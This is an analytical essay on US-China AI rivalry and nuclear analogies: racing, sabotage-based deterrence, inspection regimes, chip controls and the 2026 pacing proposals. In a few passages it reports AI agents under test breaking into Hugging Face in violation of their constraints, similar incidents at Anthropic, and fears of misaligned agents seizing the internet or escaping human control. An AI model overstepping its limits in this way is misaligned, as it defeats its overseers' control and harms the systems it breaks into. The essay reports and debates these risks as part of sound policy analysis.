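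The Chinese press still publishes warnings about AI. In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), published in February, Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that superintelligence might be hard to control and that safety should come first. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that has goals in conflict with people's and threatens human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may reflect only the journal's own view.

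### Talks and new controls in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Amodei called for the American industry to slow down without letting China take the lead. Trump replied that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. China was no more receptive, and rejected the idea that it was in a "malicious competition" with the United States, according to BBC Mundo's *China rechaza la idea de que está en una “competencia maliciosa”*. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in Singapore's Straits Times, says that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart.

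Later that month Xi made a state visit to Washington. He and Trump agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about the technology. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. Chinese companies had been renting computing power in foreign data centres with chips they could not buy. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with a significant amount of computing power. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump spoke against global regulation of AI, and Xi called for the technology to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation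 as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more specifically that they had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Such a promise would be hard to verify, because satellites can be used to count missile silos but not to tell whether an officer or a program chose a target.

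In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He also said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own, and that it was probably many years behind. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

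## Proposals to treat advanced AI like the bomb

Some American writers and officials have used the history of nuclear weapons to recommend how governments should handle superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. One group wants the United States to build it first, as it did the bomb. Another wants the United States and China to deter each other from building it, and others want an international agency to inspect the work. These recommendations conflict, because supporters of deterrence expect rivals to sabotage a crash programme to build superintelligence first.

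### An AI Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicted that superintelligence would do the work of billions of scientists and could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and might even let the leading country find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers and destroy its nuclear forces before they could be used.

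He also thought a lead would make AI safer. With a lead of two years rather than two months, a country could stop for six months to check that it could control its new systems and still be ahead. He called a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could break it quickly and gain too much by doing so. His model was nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up weapons, and backed the bargain with military power.

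*The Project*, another essay in the series, predicted that the government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner argued that start-ups could not keep Chinese spies out, and that a chief executive should not command superintelligence, just as one should not command a nuclear arsenal. He expected an arrangement similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, though Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes the proposal as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. Aschenbrenner said he was mainly making a prediction, but he also called the project "the only sane" option. As of December 2026, the leading laboratories are still private companies.

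Five months after the essays appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made its proposed AI Manhattan Project the first of 32 recommendations to Congress, according to MeriTalk. The Commission defined AGI as a system at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* points out that the Commission did not say how the government should invest the money for the project.

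The strongest argument for government involvement is the risk of theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report that found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. This is a good reason for guarding the laboratories, but not for speeding up their work. Even the guards at Los Alamos failed to keep Soviet spies out. Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, concludes that equally strict security around AI would leave rivals close behind.

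President Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025, printed in the Federal Register (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. But the Genesis Mission is a programme to use AI in science. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes "Genesis Mission" to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* reports that the department will build a shared AI platform for scientific discovery. The department will also collect public, federally funded and proprietary data for researchers, according to Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025).

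None of this is a crash programme to build AGI. An executive order can direct how a department uses the money it has, but only Congress can appropriate more. To match the Manhattan Project's share of the economy in 1944, Congress would have to provide roughly $120 billion a year.

### Whether racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the two premises of Aschenbrenner's argument but draws the opposite conclusion. The premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. China would then see an American project as a threat to its existence. If Chinese spies could get into the project, China would keep up and the United States would gain no lead. If they could not, China would have more reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished.

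Katzke and Futerman consider how the United States might avoid this. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might try to hide its project, but the construction, electricity use and movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be very close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use to work on safety.

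They make a similar argument about control. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap. Such a leap would also leave the least time to learn how to control the new system. Even if the Americans did control it, the few people in charge would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so a race meant to protect democracy from China could end it in the United States.

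This argument will not persuade anyone who rejects its premises. In a 2025 RAND essay collection, the political scientist James Fearon argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent. If he is right, coming second would be less disastrous and China would have less reason to attack. Fearon also asked how anyone could usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. Their reply shows that governments should not ignore superintelligence, but does not answer Fearon's point about countermeasures.

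Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", their name for the Stag Hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their table lists the other two payoffs in a confusing order, but the text implies that a state racing alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival races, holding back has an expected payoff of 10 − 10*p* and racing has one of 2 − *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is below eight-ninths, so an agreement could hold even if inspectors missed a lot.

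That comforting result depends on the 0. Elsewhere in the paper, Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. Inspectors would have to bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent to change that decision, which is much harder.

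The danger of war could reverse the decision again. If building superintelligence also carried a 15 per cent chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk would be about 24 per cent and the United States should hold back. The case against racing therefore depends partly on whether China would attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who were falling behind regularly started direct military conflicts, but players risk much less than governments do.

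Rendall and colleagues are less sure that China would attack. They think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They consider an attack more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. A race would also make any crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more dangerous.

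The three risks in their title are war, the United States losing the race, and people losing control of AI. They also question whether an American lead would make AI safer, since the government would have to choose to use that lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. Its record supports their doubt. In May 2026 Trump cited the American lead as a reason to postpone even a voluntary scheme for sharing new models with the government.

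### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also oppose an AI Manhattan Project, although Schmidt and Wang had both helped to promote the race with China. They expect China would not wait for the United States to finish. They instead propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modeled on mutually assured destruction.

The theory starts from the claim that no great power can tolerate a rival's superintelligence. A rival that controlled it could dominate everyone else, and a rival that lost control of it would put everyone in danger. Each power therefore threatens to disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance. It would begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its data or make its chips fail. If that did not work, it could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally fire missiles at the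 building or threaten other targets. Knowing this, no power would make a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe this stand-off already exists because data centres are so hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and a large project could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Saboteurs could still reach an underground data centre during construction.

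Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side can see what the other has. Satellites can find large data centres but cannot show whether the computers inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a laboratory's code and report only whether it was keeping to the rules. They also think espionage would be easy, since at most companies a spy would need only a flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, that its maker had not found. That is much better access than the CIA had to Soviet missile factories. But even the developers cannot reliably predict what a training run will produce, so a spy who read all their messages might not be able to either.

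Red lines are harder to draw for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is obvious, but governments may disagree about which AI projects are "destabilizing", the kind MAIM is meant to deter. Hendrycks and colleagues consider AI research that runs without people the most dangerous step, as opposed to research in which AI assists them. A laboratory could move from one to the other over several months, with no clear moment when a rival could say it had crossed a line. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining such thresholds among the problems that have no clear boundaries and need continual attention.

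Another weakness is that sabotage is hard to attribute. A country can usually tell who has fired a missile at it, but training runs often fail on their own. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it would let a state sabotage a run with little diplomatic fallout. But a government that blames a software bug will try again, so the sabotage delays the project without deterring anyone. A government whose run failed because of a real bug might also blame its rival. Hendrycks and colleagues warn, in a passage about attacks on power grids, that uncertainty about the attacker can lead to escalation.

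A nuclear power can deter an attack even if only a few of its weapons would survive, whereas a saboteur has to stop every dangerous project. Suppose five missiles survive an attack and each has an even chance of reaching its target. The chance that at least one gets through is 97 per cent. Suppose instead that a rival has five AI projects and the saboteur has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each. The chance of stopping all five is only 59 per cent, and the rival can rebuild.

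Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a state can also threaten targets unrelated to AI, so it need not stop every project. But that would mean threatening a nuclear power over something it was building on its own territory. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb, and decided against it. Hendrycks and colleagues' main example of successful sabotage, the Stuxnet computer worm, damaged nuclear facilities in Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

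Another problem is that sabotage works only until the rival succeeds, so a government that is unsure how close the rival is has a reason to act early. A country with missiles hidden in submarines, by contrast, can wait to see whether it is really under attack. The ABM Treaty was supposed to reduce the pressure to act early, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose a similar agreement not to fortify data centres. Such an agreement would keep sabotage possible for longer, but it could not protect anyone from an unexpectedly fast breakthrough.

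The theory is more convincing as a warning about how China might respond to an American Manhattan Project than as a plan for keeping the peace. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that fear of sabotage will persuade both sides to accept inspections and eventually develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision. They do not want the stand-off to last for decades.

### An agency like the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. In 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI proposed a similar body for superintelligence. Such an agency could set safety standards, do research and check compliance. Hatz finds that scholars often discuss the idea but most also stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, software is harder to monitor than uranium, and AI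 may change faster than an agency can. Governments also disagree about the risks of AI, whereas Hiroshima had shown them what an atomic bomb could do.

Many supporters reply that inspectors could count chips instead of examining software. Mauricio Baker, in one of the studies Hatz reviews, argues that this could make AI agreements about as easy to verify as nuclear ones, if governments prepare the methods in time. Hendrycks and colleagues want to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, citing a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. Under their proposal, sellers would need a licence for each shipment, officials would visit data centres, and chips would shut down if they detected that they had crossed a forbidden border.

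However, chips are harder to control reliably than uranium. They give off no radiation, and someone who steals a model's weights can copy them without training anything, which isn't possible with a bomb. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Counting chips might therefore work for some years but not indefinitely.

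The IAEA is also limited politically, because most of its inspections take place in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the recognised nuclear powers have kept theirs. A similar AI agency could slow the spread of dangerous systems to other countries but would do little to restrain the United States and China. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, whom Hatz cites, argue that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" means.

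An agreement between the two leaders would have to overcome the fear of inspectors that held Khrushchev back. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because inspections good enough to prove compliance often reveal other secrets. The problem is worst for technologies that armies and civilians use in the same way and that are found throughout the economy. AI in general is such a technology, but Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is different because it would need the largest data centres, which governments could keep separate from military computers, and because no economy depends on it yet.

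The weak point of these proposals is the assumption that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI development. Companies are trying to reach superintelligence by improving the models they sell, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe several of these efforts as corporate "AI Manhattan Projects". An inspector at a data centre might find that a single training run is producing both next year's commercial product and the next step towards superintelligence. Any workable agreement would probably have to limit some commercial models too.

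### How good the analogy is

Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where AI and nuclear weapons differ. The 43 works in Hatz's review draw on nuclear history for ideas about deterrence, for warnings such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, and for evidence that governments once took radical proposals seriously. It is also useful to find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a fair defence of the scholarship, but Hatz included only works that used the nuclear record to make recommendations about AI. People who considered the comparison worthless were unlikely to have written such a work, so the review cannot show how often the comparison misleads.

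The most optimistic works Hatz found were about nuclear power stations. They propose requiring AI developers to show in advance that risks are below a set limit, report accidents and near misses, and carry insurance against disasters. A government can adopt such rules by itself, and they would make sense even if it had no rival.

Unlike the bomb, AI has uses throughout the economy. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, compares AI to electricity. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, but private companies developed and spread it, and the government remained mostly a customer. If AI is like electricity, a country will gain more from using it widely than from one secret laboratory. Aschenbrenner answers that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, which came after the weapon. His analogy works only if most of the military advantage comes from one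 sudden breakthrough.

Unlike the bomb, AI began in private hands. In 1942 the American government could decide whether a nuclear industry would exist. Today companies already employ the AI experts, own the computers and serve as many as a billion users, so a president who wanted to start or stop a Manhattan Project for AI would have to take over or hire an existing industry.

AI capability is also hard to measure. Satellite photographs ended the missile gap because missiles on launchers can be counted. Anyone can test a model that a company has released, but governments have to guess what unreleased models can do. Rendall and colleagues point out that even the available tests are imprecise and often wrong. They worry that two governments could each believe they were ahead and go to war expecting to win.

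The most serious difference is that AI might act against its owners. A bomb can explode by accident, but it has no goals and cannot resist being dismantled. Rendall and colleagues cite a July 2026 case in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Those agents were far from superintelligent, but they had broken rules meant to constrain them.

This danger gives rivals a reason to help each other, because neither would benefit if the other lost control. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety methods, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about locks for nuclear weapons. But in one study covered in Hatz's review, Jeffrey Ding found that sharing more complex nuclear safety techniques required a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. In another, Eoghan Stafford and colleagues used a model to show that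 work on safety can increase the danger if it encourages competitors to release immature systems sooner.

Some Manhattan Project physicists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues report that Arthur Compton told Oppenheimer the highest acceptable chance of this was three in a million. Compton later said it would have been better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to take a greater risk, even though in 1942 he had expected German atomic bombs within a year. Before they tested the bomb, the physicists could calculate that the danger was below his limit. Nobody can yet calculate the equivalent risk for superintelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race to build it would accept a risk of more than one in ten.

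## How AI safety advocates have used and resisted the security argument

In a one-sentence statement published in May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement, including Altman and Amodei.

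The signers framed AI as a security threat to humanity. Eighteen months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission cast China as the threat instead. The choice affects the remedy, because building AI faster makes things worse if AI is the danger but can look like self-defence if China is. People worried about AI have since made both arguments to governments, often together.

### Nuclear war or nuclear winter

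Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack criticised the comparison with nuclear war in *Today's AI Threat*, a 2024 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They thought the comparison encouraged people to picture an AI disaster as happening all at once, like a thermonuclear war. They warned that such all-or-nothing thinking had driven some of the most dangerous dynamics of the nuclear arms race.

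Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack suggested nuclear winter as a better model. In the 1980s scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests, starving people in countries no bomb had hit. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack expected AI to do harm in a similar way, by disrupting systems that depend on one another. They pointed to disinformation, political polarisation and fake media as damage already under way.

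The signers claimed less than this criticism suggests. They ranked AI with pandemics as well as nuclear war, and did not say how quickly a disaster would unfold. But nuclear winter would have been a better comparison for anyone who wanted to discourage a race. A country may want the bomb before its rivals get it, but a nuclear winter would starve the attacker's own people even if nobody fired back.

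Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described a more severe harm than those Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack listed. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Such a disaster would spread from system to system, as Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack expected, but much faster than a famine.

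### Chip controls and the entente

AI safety researchers supplied some of the reasoning behind the American chip controls. The Cairo Review traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling the computing power it needs. A government could use this method to restrain its own companies, but American officials applied it to China. Biden's officials also drew on research centres that Open Philanthropy funded.

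Anthropic, whose founders wanted to make AI safer, argued for chip controls in the language of national security. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December 2025, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. He also said that AI companies had a responsibility to put American national security first. Amodei has compared selling AI chips to China with giving nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he acknowledged that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on transparency laws and chip controls.

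In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the chip supply chain, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips from their adversaries. The allies would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported them. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. In January 2025 he added that a temporary lead might become lasting, because AI systems could help build even smarter ones.

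Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, replied in 2024 that nobody knew how to control such systems, so the entente would be racing towards something that neither side could use. The Decoder, a technology news site, called a later version of the alliance "Cold War logic in AI clothing". The Toda Peace Institute published a reply arguing that a coalition of democracies is too narrow to govern risks on the scale Amodei describes, and proposing a United Nations process to design inspections that could work between rivals who do not trust each other.

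Events have strengthened Tegmark's objection. In 2025 Amodei saw AI that builds better AI as a way for democracies to stay ahead. By September 2026 he was citing the same process as a main reason to slow down, because it could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

### Whether to speak the language of security

The case for using security language is that governments act on it. The Commerce Department imposed chip controls without waiting for Congress and then tightened them several times, while California's governor vetoed a safety bill. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), cites a newspaper article that credits "effective altruists" with some of the strongest bills to protect America's lead. Many AI safety researchers come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with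 its money and time. Advocates who refuse to discuss China also leave the subject to people who do not care about safety.

A security argument can also favour restraint. Matthew Meselson argued against germ weapons entirely in terms of American security, saying that the United States did not need them, and Nixon went further than Meselson had asked. Amodei, by contrast, argues that democracies do need powerful AI and must have it first, so officials who accept his premise can easily conclude that they should speed up.

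In the summer of 2026 the US government treated some AI models as a security matter. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing advanced models, "with few rules or transparency". Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

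Advocates who wanted the government to hold back powerful models could count this as progress. But as usually happens when something is treated as an emergency, outsiders had little chance to check whether the decisions were right. Advocates may not have caused these restrictions, because officials had their own fears about cyberattacks. In November, though, Amodei asked for a defined administrative process to prevent what he called arbitrary and secretive decisions.

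Other critics want safety advocates to stop talking about a race with China. Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's September essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes that AI will obey whichever government owns it. Bauschard also asks what a Chinese lead would consist of, since a higher score on a test matters much less than a cyberweapon that the United States could not detect or counter.

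Amodei could answer that he does not know whether powerful AI will obey, so he has to worry about both outcomes. That is consistent, but the chance that AI will not obey is a reason to go slower even when China is close behind. China has the same reason to go slower, which Amodei could use to argue for an agreement.

The practical objection to the security argument is that telling officials a Chinese lead would be catastrophic gives them a reason to reject rules that slow American companies. Companies and investors used the threat of a Chinese lead to argue against California's bill and against Trump's AI order in May 2026. They would probably have done so without safety advocates' help, so it is hard to say how much harm the advocates did.

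### Belfield's lessons and his readers' objections

Haydn Belfield wrote *Are you really in a race?* for effective altruists in 2022 because he thought they might repeat the mistakes of Leo Szilard and Daniel Ellsberg. He feared that well-meaning people working on AI safety would one day see an "AGI gap", meaning a more than 10% chance that a dangerous rival would build AGI first. They would then campaign for a crash programme costing about $84 billion a year. He thought the most likely version was an American project justified by fear of a Chinese one.

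Belfield thought his readers would recognise themselves in Ellsberg's memories of long hours, blunt arguments and a sense of mission at RAND. He had heard people in his own circle talk about skipping pensions and being willing to work without pay.

His first lesson was to make sure the race is real before joining it. The evidence he listed was researchers who suddenly stop publishing, large concentrations of computing power, government spending, and information from spies. He also advised caution when officials demand secrecy, which can protect dangerous knowledge but can also hide a weak case. People with access to secrets may enjoy feeling special too much to question them. Finally, he urged scientists not to give up their power easily, because governments cannot run a crash programme without experts to recommend it and do the work.

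A reader named Rohin questioned this last piece of advice, arguing that Szilard and his colleagues had used their power very effectively but had acted on a mistaken belief. Belfield explained that he meant scientists should not campaign for a race merely because they think it inevitable, and should be ready to leave a project once its justification has gone. He thought the threat to leave could itself change a project. Oppenheimer, Fermi and others went on helping with the hydrogen bomb programme after Truman overruled them. Ellsberg believed that the only person to leave over it was his own father, who designed factories and kept his reason secret.

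Another reader objected that Belfield had drawn his lessons from two cases that supported them, and wanted a survey of all the relevant cases. Belfield had mentioned cases in which Americans underestimated a rival, such as the first Soviet atomic bomb, but they had not affected his conclusions. He agreed that his essay could not show whether overestimating or underestimating a rival was more common. He had meant it as a cautionary tale to make someone about to support a crash programme stop and ask, "wait am I in an Ellsberg situation?"

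Belfield replied to a reader who accused him of hindsight that better information would have helped at the time. He also found it striking that the Americans kept building after they learned the truth in 1944 and 1961. This is a strong reply, because criticizing people for ignoring evidence they already had does not rely on hindsight.

One commenter suggested that AI safety advocates may be especially prone to the mistake, because people who mainly fear accidents need only believe that a rival exists, not that it is wicked. The physicists who feared a German bomb had to imagine Hitler using it, but someone who expects a careless laboratory to lose control of its AI can feel threatened by any laboratory.

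Amodei used this reasoning in his September essay, writing in a passage Bauschard quotes that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". But he also cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a reason for his proposal, and admitted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. These incidents show that American companies were not preventing the risks as reliably as he implied.

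### What safety would cost in a race

Alexander accepts the idea of a race for the sake of argument and asks how much safety rules would slow the United States down. He estimates that the country has ten times as much computing power as China, which he equates with a lead of one to two years. The rules he considers, such as those in California's SB 53, mostly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test their models for abilities that could cause catastrophes, and report what they find.

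By his estimate, METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He therefore allows $25 million for a company to do similar work. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1 per cent. People at AI laboratories told him that delay and complexity would make the real cost about ten times higher, or 1 per cent. He adds another 1 per cent for measures that advocates might seek next, such as outside audits and devices that report where chips are. Together, these costs would reduce the American advantage from 10-to-1 to about 9.8-to-1.

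Selling chips to China would make a much larger difference. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power the United States and China would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If it sold China advanced chips, it could add only 1.7 times as much. Alexander therefore doubts that people such as David Sacks, who opposed safety rules because of the race but supported chip sales, had thought carefully about the race.

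He also thinks safety rules might help the United States. Measures that stop an AI from escaping a data centre would also make it harder for Chinese spies to get in, and keeping track of chips would help officials catch people smuggling them. A modest rule that prevented a disaster would also prevent the much harsher rules a frightened government might pass afterwards.

*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply on another blog, accepts most of this but disputes the 1 per cent. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, are legal staff, but they slow the business down by much more than that. Safety rules could likewise delay many decisions and deter talented young researchers, and governments tend to add rules more readily than they remove them. If AI began to improve itself, a few lost months might decide the race. The reply also warns that China's leaders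 could quickly change their minds about superintelligence.

The reply is probably right about organisations, but Alexander's conclusion could hold even if his cost estimate is much too low. If safety rules raised the cost of training by 40 per cent, twenty times his figure, the American advantage would still be about 7 to 1, far better than the 1.7 to 1 he fears from chip sales.

Alexander's numbers also allow a rough estimate of the delay. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years and computing power grows steadily, an extra cost of 2 per cent would set the United States back three to six days, and an extra cost of 40 per cent would set it back roughly two to three and a half months. The longer delay would matter in a very close race, but Alexander was considering rules about disclosure and testing, and by the end of 2026 some of the leading AI companies were proposing much more than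 that.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

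A week later 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories later rose to 1,224. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they were not asking anyone to slow down yet.

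The signers implied that companies might slow down if they were sure the others would too. That is closer to a Stag Hunt, a more hopeful game than the prisoner's dilemma that Axios says the laboratories face. The signers also named no enemy. As employees, though, they cannot promise that their companies or governments see the situation the same way.

Amodei's September plan for a slowdown called for outside evaluators inside every leading company, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

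Amodei argued that companies in democracies could slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. He therefore wanted chip controls as well as a slowdown, because the controls would lengthen the lead and allow more time for safety work.

The limit did not satisfy people who wanted to race. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump against the proposal. The limit also complicates any agreement with China, because a United States that slows down only as far as its lead allows will never let China catch up. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to use the threat of throttling China to get a mutual deal.

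On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law to slow AI development. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, including those used only internally, and admit outside evaluators. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, explains that the government could stop a company from training a model, and thinks this comes close to requiring a licence. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day version of this rule.

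Amodei still opposed a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei responds to people who worry about China by saying he thinks the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He also supports three bills to tighten controls on chips.

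This is close to Alexander's argument, but the precautions would use up more of the lead. One wait of 60 to 90 days would take between a twelfth and a quarter of a lead of one to two years. If the lead were six months, two waits of 90 days would take nearly all of it. The actual loss would be smaller, because companies could keep working with their older models while they waited.

Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but criticises Anthropic's wider strategy. The company hopes its example will lead others to adopt better safety practices, and Amodei says this works best when Anthropic is ahead. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence too. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field.

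A few hours after Amodei published his plan, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The companies would raise the limits only as developers proved that their safeguards worked. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. But Parekh points out that Altman and Brockman gave the government no role and proposed no means of enforcement, so a company that suspected a competitor of cheating could not ask an inspector to investigate.

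Axios reported in December that Sacks had dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. In May he had objected that regulation would make the United States fall behind in the race. The new objection does not depend on China and resembles Karpf's, although Karpf wants stricter control of the industry. It is a good reason to keep Anthropic from writing the rules, but a weaker reason not to have a public agency that could stop Anthropic from training a model.

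Opponents attacked Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, for meeting Chinese scientists. If such meetings become a political liability, American scientists will find it harder to hold talks like those of the 1960s, in which Soviet scientists learned about missile defence.

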